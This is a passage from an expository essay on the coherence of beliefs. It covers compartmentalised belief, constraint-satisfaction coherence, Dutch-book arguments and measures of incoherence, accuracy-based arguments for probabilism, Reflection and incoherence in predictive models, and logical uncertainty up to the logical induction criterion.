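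Elga and Rayo place limits on this. An agent that has both "It is sunny and windy" and "It is sunny" in mind must respect the obvious logical relation between them in the row that applies, so it cannot be more confident of the first than of the second. Having beliefs in separate rows therefore does not make a contradiction acceptable once the agent attends to all the beliefs involved and the obvious steps that connect them. The rows must also describe the agent reasonably systematically. If every choice had its own row, the table would only list what the agent does, without explaining it.

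A divided agent can also have reason to unify its beliefs. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as something an agent can choose to do, with benefits and drawbacks like any other action. In their simple model, once the agent has worked out a logical relation, that information becomes available in every row. So an agent that can avoid a serious mistake by thinking for a moment ought to do so, and will often end up less divided. But an agent that never has a reason to combine two of its compartments may leave them in conflict indefinitely.

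None of this determines exactly how many compartments an agent has, but it does suggest a fair test. We should be able to identify a compartment by something other than the contradiction it would excuse. The crossword solver's compartments pass this test because we can predict her behavior from whether someone has just mentioned "dreamt". Putting Macaw's answers in separate compartments just because they conflict would explain nothing about Macaw.

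Compartments don't solve the preface paradox, though. They explain why people overlook contradictions, and Lewis was describing one that he had overlooked and since corrected. The author has the whole book in view when she writes the preface, notices that her beliefs are inconsistent, and still has no good reason to change them.

### Coherence as the best compromise

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) presents a theory from cognitive science that does not require everything to fit. An agent looks for the best compromise between positive constraints, which link elements that support each other, and negative constraints, which link elements that conflict. The agent satisfies a positive constraint by accepting both elements or rejecting both, and a negative constraint by accepting exactly one. The elements may be propositions, goals or parts of an image, and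 each constraint has a weight that expresses its strength. The most coherent division into accepted and rejected elements has the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints. Thagard and Verbeurgt call this total W, which is different from Easwaran's W.

The dinner host's problem fits this scheme if the elements are the propositions that Ann, Bob and Cara are coming. A = B and B = C are positive constraints, and A ≠ C is a negative one. No guest list satisfies all three constraints, but three of the four patterns satisfy two, so those three tie if the weights are equal. Suppose instead that the host weights the constraints by confidence, giving 5 to A = B, 4 to B = C and 3 to A ≠ C.

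| Pattern | A = B | B = C | A ≠ C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three guests do the same | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Cara differs from the other two | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Ann differs from the other two | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Bob differs from the other two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best pattern satisfies 9 of the 12 points by giving up the weakest constraint. But "everyone comes" and "nobody comes" score the same, so the host still doesn't know whether to cook. Blokpoel and van Rooij, in their textbook chapter *Coherence*, object that a person could reverse every belief and remain equally coherent on this theory. Thagard and Verbeurgt address this by giving extra weight to certain elements, such as reports of observations, while still allowing the agent to reject them. If the host has just heard Ann accept the invitation, the extra weight makes "everyone comes" score higher.

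Thagard and Verbeurgt's negative constraint also differs from the ordinary ban on contradiction. "Not both P and Q" allows an agent to reject both, but a negative constraint is satisfied only if the agent accepts exactly one. The two rules give the same result for P and not-P, since one of those must be true. They differ for one of Thagard and Verbeurgt's own examples, that you can't go to Paris and London at the same time. Staying at home is consistent, but it violates the negative constraint between the two trips.

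The most coherent set of beliefs can even contain a contradiction. Suppose a detective knows that one of four suspects committed a crime alone. The four propositions naming a sole culprit conflict in pairs, which gives six negative constraints. If all six have equal weight, accepting one proposition satisfies three constraints, while accepting two satisfies four. The most coherent division therefore accepts two propositions that each name a different sole culprit. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge in a note that a coherence theory of truth may need a stricter condition, because inconsistent propositions can never both be true.

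Finding the most coherent division is NP-hard. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove this using MAX CUT, an NP-complete problem that asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each point becomes an element and each link becomes a negative constraint, the most coherent division is also the best cut, so finding it is at least as hard as solving MAX CUT. As with large networks of "same" and "different" beliefs, the difficulty lies in choosing which constraints to give up, not in checking whether all of them can be satisfied.

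Even so, approximate methods can work well. The simplest takes one element at a time and accepts or rejects it, whichever adds more weight, but it may accept whichever of two rival hypotheses it considers first. Thagard and Verbeurgt think this may describe how people sometimes reason. They also adapt a method for MAX CUT that guarantees at least 0.878 of the greatest possible weight. In their tests, neural networks without such a guarantee gave equivalent results, except in how they broke ties.

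However, the guarantee covers only weight. Blokpoel and van Rooij note that a division with nearly the greatest weight can still differ arbitrarily from the best one in what it accepts. In the dinner example, the pattern where Cara differs scores 8 out of a possible 9, or about 0.89, which satisfies the guarantee but could leave Cara without a chair.

A more basic limitation is that each constraint links only two elements. Thagard and Verbeurgt say in a note that their theory cannot handle three or more propositions that are inconsistent only together. The host's problem avoided this because its elements were the guests and its constraints were the host's beliefs about them. No two of Macaw's three answers are inconsistent, so if the answers are the elements, there is no logical basis for a negative constraint between them, and the agent can accept all three.

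Adding the missing conclusion sometimes avoids this problem. Joseph, Dellunde and colleagues, in *Formalizing Deductive Coherence*, calculate weights from logical deductions. A link has strength 1 if one proposition follows from the other, one half if the deduction needs one further premise, and −1 if the two contradict each other. If we add "A sparrow has feet" to Macaw's three answers, it gets a link of one half to "A sparrow is a bird", 1 to "If a sparrow is a bird, it has feet", and −1 to "A sparrow does not have feet". Accepting Macaw's answers and rejecting the new proposition satisfies only the negative link, for a total strength of 1. Accepting the new proposition in place of Macaw's denial satisfies all three links, for a total of 2.5. The contradiction now counts against Macaw's answers, but only because someone has worked out what the first two imply.

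## Coherence of degrees of belief

The author of the preface can keep all her opinions if they are credences, but credences can also conflict. Someone whose credence is 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't has made a mistake, although either credence would be reasonable on its own. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a general account of such mistakes by treating credences as prices.

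### Credences as prices

Suppose an agent has credences p₁, …, pₙ in the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ. De Finetti assumed that the agent regards pᵢ as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if Eᵢ is true and nothing if it is false, and that it will buy or sell as many of these tickets as a bettor likes. A bettor who buys bᵢ tickets pays bᵢpᵢ and receives bᵢ if Eᵢ is true. A negative bᵢ means that the bettor sells. In a world w, the bettor's total profit is

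b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ),

where wᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is true in w and 0 if it is false. The bettor has a Dutch book if this profit is positive in every world. De Finetti's theorem states that, for finitely many propositions, no Dutch book exists exactly when some probability distribution over the worlds gives each Eᵢ the probability pᵢ.

One direction is easy to prove. If a distribution fits the credences, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of bets has an expected profit of zero and therefore cannot make a profit in every world.

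The other direction uses geometry. We can treat the n credences as the coordinates of a point, and each world as a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of the worlds, and they form a convex set. If the agent's credences lie outside this set, a flat surface separates them from it. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the stakes, and because every world lies on the far side, the bets make money in every world. For rain and no rain, the worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the set is the line segment between them. Credences on this segment add up to 1, so the point (0.6, 0.6) lies outside it.

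Consistency is the special case of coherence in which every credence is 0 or 1. If a probability distribution over worlds fits these credences, then at least one world has positive probability, and any such world must make true everything the agent is sure of and make false everything it rules out. Conversely, if a world meets these conditions, the distribution that gives it probability 1 fits the credences.

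### How incoherent is incoherent?

The size of a sure loss is a poor measure of incoherence by itself, because a bettor can double it by doubling every stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books against language-model agents, therefore records only whether one exists. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divided the sure loss by the amount one of the parties has at risk. The arbitrage profit, a measure of this type, is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1.

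A computer can find the stakes by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to constraints that contain no squares or products of the unknowns. The unknowns are the stakes and a number t. The program makes t as large as possible while keeping the profit in every world at least t. This is fast if the list of worlds is short.

The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent credences, where distance is the largest difference on any single proposition. This follows from a game between the bettor and an opponent who chooses a distribution over worlds. If the bettor moves first, the opponent picks the worst world for the bettor, and the outcome is the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the proposition whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability and earns that difference, so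 the opponent chooses the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible. The outcome is then the distance. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a game like this, so the two outcomes are equal.

In the rain example, the bettor sells half a ticket on rain and half a ticket on no rain for 0.3 each. The bettor pays out 0.5 whatever the weather, for a profit of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which are 0.1 away. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) work through the same numbers in *Measures of incoherence*.

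The stock forecasts give 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap and 0.8167 to the combined range, which is 0.0334 more than the sum of the two. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one. The payouts cancel in every world, and the difference in price leaves a profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. Raising the two lower credences and reducing the highest, each by that amount, makes the three coherent.

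The dinner host might be certain of A = B, of B = C and of A ≠ C. The bettor sells the host a third of a ticket on each belief for a total of 1. At most two of the three can be true, so the bettor pays out at most 2/3 and keeps at least 1/3. The nearest coherent credences are 2/3 in each belief, which result from giving probability 1/3 to each of the three patterns in which exactly one belief is false.

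De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that sure loss equals distance in a more general setting that also allows conditional probabilities and intervals. They credit Robert Nau with similar earlier results. They also prove a matching result for a different limit on the bettor, who may stake up to 1 on each bet, however many bets there are. The guaranteed profit then equals the smallest possible sum of differences between the given credences and coherent ones. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits this result to De Bona and Finger and uses a weighted version of it.

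| Credences | Profit if all stakes total 1 | Profit if each stake is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in no rain | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two separate ranges, 0.8167 for both combined | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 1 in each of the host's three beliefs | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1 in each of the author's 101 beliefs | 0.0099 | 1 |

The two limits give different results for the last two rows. If the author were certain of each claim and also certain that one of them was false, the arbitrage profit against her would be only 1/101 under a limit on the total stakes, because coherent credences of 100/101 in everything are very close to hers. De Bona and Finger relate this to Knight's measure for yes/no beliefs, which is the highest probability that every belief can have at the same time. The arbitrage profit against someone certain of all the beliefs is 1 minus that probability, so it is small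 when a contradiction is spread over many beliefs. With a separate limit on each stake, the author and the host are equally incoherent.

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, argues that one betting measure, together with its matching distance, best captures how incoherent someone is overall. According to De Bona and Finger, she fixes the size of each bet instead of the total. They found that some incoherent credences go undetected if every stake must be exactly −1, 0 or 1, so they allow any stake from −1 to 1. Other limits work less well. For example, if we cap only what the bettor could lose, an agent who is certain of both P and not-P has no finite score, because a bettor who sells the agent tickets for 1 each can never lose on any of them.

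The arbitrage profit also doesn't determine how to repair incoherent credences. If the person with the rain forecasts also had a credence of 0.3 in some unrelated proposition, a repair could keep it at 0.3 or move it to 0.25 without changing the largest gap, so the nearest coherent credences are not unique. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) instead adds up a penalty over all the propositions, and gives conditions under which only one coherent set has the lowest total.

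### Bettors who can combine only a few propositions

Any two of the host's three certainties can be true together, so certainty about both is coherent. A bettor who could use only two of them would therefore have no guaranteed gain. A bettor likewise needs to combine three tickets to exploit the stock forecasts, but only two for the rain forecasts.

Dragonevskiy turns this into a hierarchy of bettors, ranked by the number k of propositions they may combine in one book. A bettor limited to k propositions earns the largest arbitrage profit available within any single group the bettor may use, and so tests local coherence. Raising k never lowers the profit, and a bettor who can combine all the propositions tests whether all the degrees of belief are coherent together. In Dragonevskiy's version, each group must also match a rule of inference. Groups containing P and not-P are first allowed at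 k = 2, and groups for conjunctions at k = 3.

Every level of the hierarchy misses some incoherent credences. In the ring of ten guests with nine "same" links and one "different" link, at most nine of the ten beliefs can be true, so equal credences in all ten are coherent only up to 0.9. If the host's credence in each is 0.95, a bettor who can combine all ten can guarantee a profit of 0.05. A bettor limited to nine cannot guarantee a profit, because any nine of the beliefs can be true or false in any combination, which makes any credences in them coherent.

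For a fixed k, the number of steps needed to check every group grows only polynomially with the number of propositions, as long as one can tell which truth values the members of a group can have together. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that checking all the credences at once is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, since certainties are a special case of credences. But if n credences are coherent, they fit some distribution that gives a positive probability to at most n + 1 worlds, so listing those worlds with their probabilities gives a short proof of coherence.

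Checking credences for coherence can be harder than checking the corresponding yes/no beliefs for consistency. Suppose a host has opinions only about whether each guest will come and whether certain pairs will both come. There is a fast way to check these opinions if they are yes/no beliefs, but Itamar Pitowsky showed in 1991 that the problem is already NP-complete if they are credences. De Bona and Finger report that, in practice, programs that generate worlds only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities.

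### Why should a believer bet?

De Finetti's theorem is beyond dispute, but philosophers disagree about what it requires of anyone. Frank Ramsey had the idea of the Dutch book before de Finetti, in the 1920s, but mentioned it only in passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* says his brief mention led to a good deal of later confusion about what he meant to show and whether a convincing version of the argument exists.

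An obvious objection to the betting argument is that nobody has to bet. Someone with incoherent credences can decline every bet, or notice the bettor's plan and refuse the last ticket. Most people also care more about a large loss than about an equal gain, so the price they would pay for a ticket doesn't depend only on how likely they think it is to pay out. Alan Hájek raised another objection in 2005. The person with the rain forecasts would buy both tickets for 1.20 and lose 0.20 for certain, but would just as willingly sell both for 1.20 and gain 0.20 for certain. If a possible sure loss shows that credences are irrational, a possible sure gain might seem to show that they are admirable.

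Defenders usually answer that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistent valuation. Tickets on rain and on no rain together guarantee a payment of 1, but this person values them at 1.20. They have therefore put two different values on the same thing, which is a mistake whether or not anyone exploits it, and Hájek's sure gain comes from the same mistake. This diagnosis seems right to me, except that it assumes two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Someone who doubts that credences in incompatible propositions should add up may well doubt that too.

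Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, ties the argument more closely to logic. Sentences are logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their words makes them all true. Mahtani likewise calls an agent incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The rain forecasts fail this test because the bets would lose whatever "rain" meant. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in "Hesperus is visible tonight" and 0.2 in "Phosphorus is visible tonight" passes it. They would lose money in every possible world, since both names refer to Venus, but their error is ignorance of that astronomical fact.

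De Finetti also assumed that the agent buys and sells at the same price, which real traders rarely do. An agent might pay up to 0.4 for a ticket on rain and sell one only for 0.6 or more, with the same two prices for a ticket on no rain. Dragonevskiy restates Peter Walley's 1991 result that an agent with such intervals avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent credences lie inside all of them. This agent avoids a sure loss because credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are coherent and lie inside both intervals. The betting argument therefore applies in full only to agents that treat each credence as both a buying and a selling price, and it gives no reason to have credences that precise.

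### Accuracy without bets

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce argued, without appealing to bets, that incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth, whatever the truth is. One way to measure this distance is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its truth value (1 or 0). Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both credences to 0.5 lowers the error to 0.50 in either case.

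Predd and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent credences in finitely many propositions, some coherent credences have a lower error in every world. They also prove that no alternative to coherent credences does at least as well in every world. Both results hold for squared error and for any other continuous score that is added up over propositions and is strictly proper, which means that someone with a credence of p expects the best score only from reporting p.

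For squared error, the proof uses the same solid as de Finetti's theorem. The error is the squared distance from the agent's credences to the point for the actual world. Moving the credences to the nearest point of the solid reduces the error in every world by at least the square of the distance moved. For the rain forecasts, the reduction is at least 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Dragonevskiy points out that the argument works on every rung of the ladder, so repairing only the local incoherence also lowers the error in every world.

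If the host is certain of all three dinner beliefs, the error is 1 when two of them are true and 3 when none are. Credences of 2/3 reduce these errors to 0.67 and 1.33. Easwaran's scoring of yes/no beliefs could allow all three beliefs if the penalty for falsehood was low, but it had no option between believing and not believing. However, when incoherence is small, the guaranteed reduction in error from removing it is also very small. For the stock forecasts, it is about 0.0004.

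The argument depends heavily on the score. Suppose we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares in a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner. Credences of 1/3 that each ticket will win have an error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Credences of 0 for every ticket are incoherent, but their error is only 1, whichever ticket wins. Restricting the argument to strictly proper scores removes this result, but a critic can reply that the restriction was chosen to protect coherent credences. Joyce later defended it by arguing that any coherent credences could be the right ones for someone who knew the objective chances, so a score should not rule them out in advance. The requirement of continuity matters less. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces it with a weaker condition and proves that this condition cannot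 be improved.

Evidence raises a different difficulty. Suppose a reliable forecast supports a credence of 0.6 in rain. The sensible repair is to lower the credence in no rain from 0.6 to 0.4. But if it stays dry, the repaired credences have an error of 0.72, which is worse than the original 0.52. The only coherent credences that beat the original in both worlds put rain between about 0.49 and 0.51, which the evidence doesn't support. Easwaran and Fitelson raised a worry of this type in 2012. The accuracy argument can show that credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are flawed, but it doesn't determine which credences the agent should adopt instead.

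Betting and accuracy are closely related. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that avoiding a Dutch book is equivalent to avoiding this sort of domination for a large class of strictly proper scores. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) uses a theorem of Schervish's to derive measures of inaccuracy from the practical losses a credence can be expected to cause.

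Suppose someone offers an agent a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a random price between 0 and 1, and the agent buys if the price is below its credence q. If it rains, the agent should have bought at any price, and it misses an average gain of (1 − q)²/2. If it stays dry, the agent should never have bought, and it loses q²/2 on average. In both cases the expected loss is half the squared error. This gives a better answer to the objection that nobody has to bet. An agent that acts on its credences faces choices at odds it didn't pick, so inaccurate credences lead to expected losses even when no one is trying to exploit it.

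### Today's prediction and tomorrow's

An agent that learns can also contradict itself over time. Suppose its credence that a drug will pass its trial is 0.60, and it thinks an upcoming interim report is equally likely to move that credence to 0.80 or to 0.50. Its expected credence after the report is then 0.65, so it has no reason to stay at 0.60 now. Bas van Fraassen (1984) defended a principle he called Reflection, which implies that today's credence should equal the expected value of tomorrow's.

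A bettor can exploit the difference. The agent now values a ticket that pays 1 if the drug fails at 0.40. After the report it will value the ticket at 0.20 or 0.50, which averages 0.35. The bettor makes three trades, each at the agent's own price:

1. Before the report, the bettor sells the agent the failure ticket for 0.40.
2. Also before the report, the bettor pays the agent 0.35 for a contract that will pay whatever the agent thinks the failure ticket is worth after the report.
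3. After the report, the bettor buys the failure ticket back at the agent's new price.

The agent pays out the same amount on the contract as it receives for the ticket, so it loses 0.05 whatever the report says and whether or not the drug passes.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate the most that anyone can extract in this way in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the probability in today's prediction and the expected probability after the update. If the agent must always be able to cover the largest possible payments on the contracts it has sold, the maximum sure loss is D/(1 + D) of its initial wealth. In the drug example, D is 0.05, so the maximum loss is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

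Schervish and colleagues had found a formula of the same form for the common statistical practice of testing every hypothesis at the 5% level, however noisy the data. In one of their examples, this practice amounts to starting with a probability of 0.7586 for a hypothesis at one noise level and 0.6676 at another. The difference of 0.0910 gives a maximum rate of loss of about 0.083.

Today's credence should sometimes differ from tomorrow's expected credence. Someone who knows that a drink tonight will make her overconfident about driving should not be equally confident now. She would still lose money on the three trades, but David Christensen points out that a bettor can also take money from a married couple who disagree, without either spouse being irrational. According to Mahtani, the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails, although the one for the laws of probability succeeds. Reflection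 is more convincing for an agent that endorses its own way of updating.

An agent can also meet this condition while updating in the wrong direction. Suppose its credence in a pass is 0.60 and it considers good and bad news equally likely. It meets the condition if it expects to move to 0.80 after good news and 0.40 after bad news, but also if it expects to move to 0.40 after good news and 0.80 after bad news. Bayesian conditioning is stricter because the agent's current credences in combinations, such as "good news and a pass", determine its new credence after each report.

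### Measuring incoherence across updates

Reason and colleagues designed a test for models that do not update by exact conditioning, which includes most models in machine learning. They have the model simulate future data from its own predictions, update on the data, and predict again. Repeating this many times gives the average and variance of the change in the prediction. The incoherence ratio is the squared size of the average change divided by the variance. In the drug example, the changes are +0.20 and −0.10, with an average of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0225, so the ratio is 0.0025/0.0225, or about 0.11. A model that always moved from 0.60 to 0.65, whatever the report's result, would have the same sure loss but an infinite ratio, because the variance would be zero.

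Because the data come from the model itself, the ratio can be computed without correct answers and doesn't measure accuracy. It also depends on the problem and on how predictions are represented as vectors, so it can rank models only on the same problem. The study adds a significance test in the form of a betting game. A simulated bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets each round that the prediction will keep drifting in the same direction. If the model is coherent, the bettor's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If the bettor doesn't reach 20, the model may still be incoherent, because the drift may be too small to detect.

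The first of four experiments used Gaussian processes, which model unknown curves and, in their exact form, follow Bayes' rule. The test never rejected the exact form. Approximations that need less compute became more coherent as the researchers refined them. But when the researchers changed only how an approximation updated, the less coherent version was sometimes just as accurate afterwards.

On eight real datasets, being Bayesian did not guarantee coherence. BART, a Bayesian method built from decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71, not far from the 0.90 of CatBoost, a non-Bayesian tree method. Logistic regression stayed below 0.01. Some variant of TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a less accurate, nearly coherent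 model.

The remaining experiments tested whether incoherence changes the decisions of models that choose which data to collect next by estimating how much each option would reduce their uncertainty. One formula for this reduction subtracts the expected uncertainty after the update from the uncertainty of today's prediction. Another subtracts it from the uncertainty of the average future prediction. The two formulas agree for a coherent model. In the drug example, however, the first gives the report a value of 0.076 nats (a unit of information) and the second gives 0.051, because today's prediction is 0.60 and the average future prediction is 0.65.

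In a simple regression problem, an approximate model that used today's prediction chose worse data than random selection did. The same model came within 0.008 nats of exact Bayesian performance when it used the average future prediction. In tests of eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated classification problems, the two formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with a higher incoherence ratio tended to have more distorted estimates, but the ratio did not predict the loss from a changed decision, which depended on accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the loss when the formulas disagreed was 0.030 nats for one and only 0.0035 for the other, which was more accurate.

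## Coherence when consequences have not been computed

A bettor has to work out which combinations of claims are possible to assemble a Dutch book. De Finetti's definition doesn't account for this work, so credences count as incoherent whenever a Dutch book exists, even if nobody could find it. This makes little difference to forecasts about rain but matters a great deal in mathematics, where what an agent already knows may imply an answer that would take centuries to work out.

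### A credence in an unknown digit

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit, and knows no shortcut, would reasonably have a credence of 0.1 in this claim and 0.1 in each of the nine alternatives. These credences are incoherent even though they add up to 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π and so is the same in every world. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies the claim, since there is no world where the first is true and the second is false. A coherent agent can't be less sure of a claim than of something that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent's credence in the claim must be 0.

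A bettor who knows the digit can make an arbitrage profit of 0.9 against the ten credences of 0.1 by buying the right ticket for 0.1 and collecting 1. The credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain allowed a profit of only 0.1. By this measure, sensible ignorance about a digit is nine times as incoherent as an obvious mistake about the weather, and someone who was certain of a 7 without any reason would be fully coherent if the digit happened to be 7.

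To be coherent about every mathematical claim, an agent must be logically omniscient, with credence 1 in every theorem from the start. Such an agent has no logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims already settled by what it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast two people who know a computer's program but are unsure what it will output. One doesn't know the input because it depends on a coin toss, and can't find out by thinking. The other knows the input and could work out the output by thinking, but hasn't done so yet. Standard probability theory covers only the first person's uncertainty.

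I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, complained that a person offered a bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

In 1964 Haim Gaifman stated a coherence condition for the sentences of a formal language. Let T be a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A function P that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent relative to T if it meets three conditions:

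- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ.
- P(φ) = 0 whenever T proves not-φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

Gaifman showed that every such P comes from a probability distribution over the complete, consistent ways of assigning truth values that agree with T. His condition therefore extends probabilistic coherence to infinitely many sentences. A sentence that T neither proves nor refutes can have any credence between 0 and 1 that is consistent with the others. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) describe a coherent P as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

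Requiring certainty only about the axioms would not help. Each theorem follows from finitely many axioms. If P respects pure logic and assigns each of those axioms probability 1, it must also assign probability 1 to their conjunction, and therefore to the theorem.

No program can compute a coherent P for Peano arithmetic. If a program stops, Peano arithmetic can prove what it output by tracing its steps. A coherent P must therefore be right about the output of every program that stops, including programs designed to make it wrong.

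No program can calculate P for every sentence. Suppose one could. We could then write a program R that has access to its own source code, which is a standard technique. R calculates P("R outputs 0"), then outputs 1 if the answer is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. R always stops, so Peano arithmetic proves what it outputs. If P("R outputs 0") is above 1/2, R outputs 1 and the probability should have been 0. If it is 1/2 or less, R outputs 0 and the probability should have been 1. P is wrong about R in either case.

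An agent with enough time can make its credences coherent over finitely many propositions built with "and", "or" and "not", but for propositions of arithmetic even unlimited time is not enough.

### Asking less of limited reasoners

Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He observed that a person can know P, know that P implies Q, and know how to draw the inference, yet not know Q because she hasn't drawn it. He therefore made coherence depend on what the person knows. Her credence that at least one of two claims is true must equal the sum of her credences in each only if she knows that the claims exclude each other, and a Dutch book counts against her only if she knows everything it relies on.

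This allows a credence of 0.1 in the digit until she computes it. But it also allows almost any credences in someone who has thought very little. A person who had never noticed that rain and no rain exclude each other could have a credence of 0.6 in each. Garrabrant and colleagues object that if the rules are relaxed until someone has proved an implication, they don't settle what to believe before then, when people often suspect a relationship they can't yet prove.

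Gaifman returned to the subject in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He requires credences to respect only the logical relations that can be proved using sentences in a chosen finite set. If the set contains the claim about the digit but not the long calculation that settles it, a credence of 0.1 is acceptable. If the calculation is added, the agent must change its credence. As with beliefs in separate compartments, the requirement is very easy to meet when the set is small enough.

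One could instead require an agent to be coherent only in the limit. In 2012 Abram Demski described a way to do this. His process runs randomly chosen programs, treats their output as sentences, and keeps those that are consistent with T and with everything kept so far. If the process continued forever, it would produce a complete theory. The credence in a sentence is the probability that this theory contains it. No program can calculate these credences exactly, but a program can produce estimates that converge to them.

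Coherence in the limit constrains a program's credences very little at any particular moment. *Inductive Coherence* points out that a program could give arbitrary credences to a sentence until it found a proof, then switch to 1. The program could be certain both that a calculation will output 0 and that it will output 1, until the calculation finishes.

The paper proposes inductive coherence, a condition on the estimates themselves. Let Mₙ(φ) be the estimate for φ in round n. The estimate for a contradiction must tend to 0. The other two requirements apply to sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, meaning that the time to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If each sentence in such a sequence φ₁, φ₂, … provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) must converge. If T proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, the sum of their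 estimates in round n must tend to 1.

The sentences must be quick to write, but their proofs can be extremely long. Suppose that every φₙ is a theorem, and let ψₙ and χₙ both be a plain contradiction. Exactly one of the three is true, and the estimates for the contradictions tend to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1. The estimates can therefore become accurate well before anyone could find the proofs. The paper also shows that inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit. But the conditions concern only relations that T can prove, so they make the credences in the ten possible values of a remote digit add up to nearly 1 without requiring each one to be near 0.1.

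### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues get a stronger condition by returning to bets and limiting how long the bettor can think. Dragonevskiy's ladder of bettors, by contrast, limits how many propositions a bettor can combine. The definition in *Logical Induction* has five parts:

1. A deductive process publishes a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws any. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
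2. The agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. Shares work like de Finetti's tickets, so the price is the agent's credence.
3. A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day. It may use all the prices so far, including today's, but its trades must change continuously with the prices. An efficient trader works out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
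4. An open world on day n is an assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. It may violate logical relations that the list doesn't yet settle, so it can be a world only in a looser sense than before.
5. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its cash and shares, taken over all days and all the worlds open on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but rises without limit.

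The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and an agent whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence appears on the list on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50, and in some open world its shares are worthless. From day 20 its shares are worth 1 each in every open world, so after n days its profit is 0.50 × n. Its loss never exceeds 9.50 and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the prices.

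A trader that knew the 87,653rd digit of π could also make money by buying shares at 0.10, but its total profit would be finite as long as the price moved towards 1 quickly enough after the proof appeared. An agent violates the criterion by never correcting a mistake that an efficient program can keep exploiting, not by being ignorant of one fact, or even a million.

A trader can profit from a sentence even if the deductive process never settles it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences φ and ψ that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys 10 shares in φ at 0.20 and 10 in ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least 10 together. If the agent kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit them by repeating the purchase. A trader can therefore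 correct inconsistent prices without knowing what either sentence means.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

The proof that such prices exist combines all the efficient traders into one large trader and then finds prices at which that trader cannot make much money.
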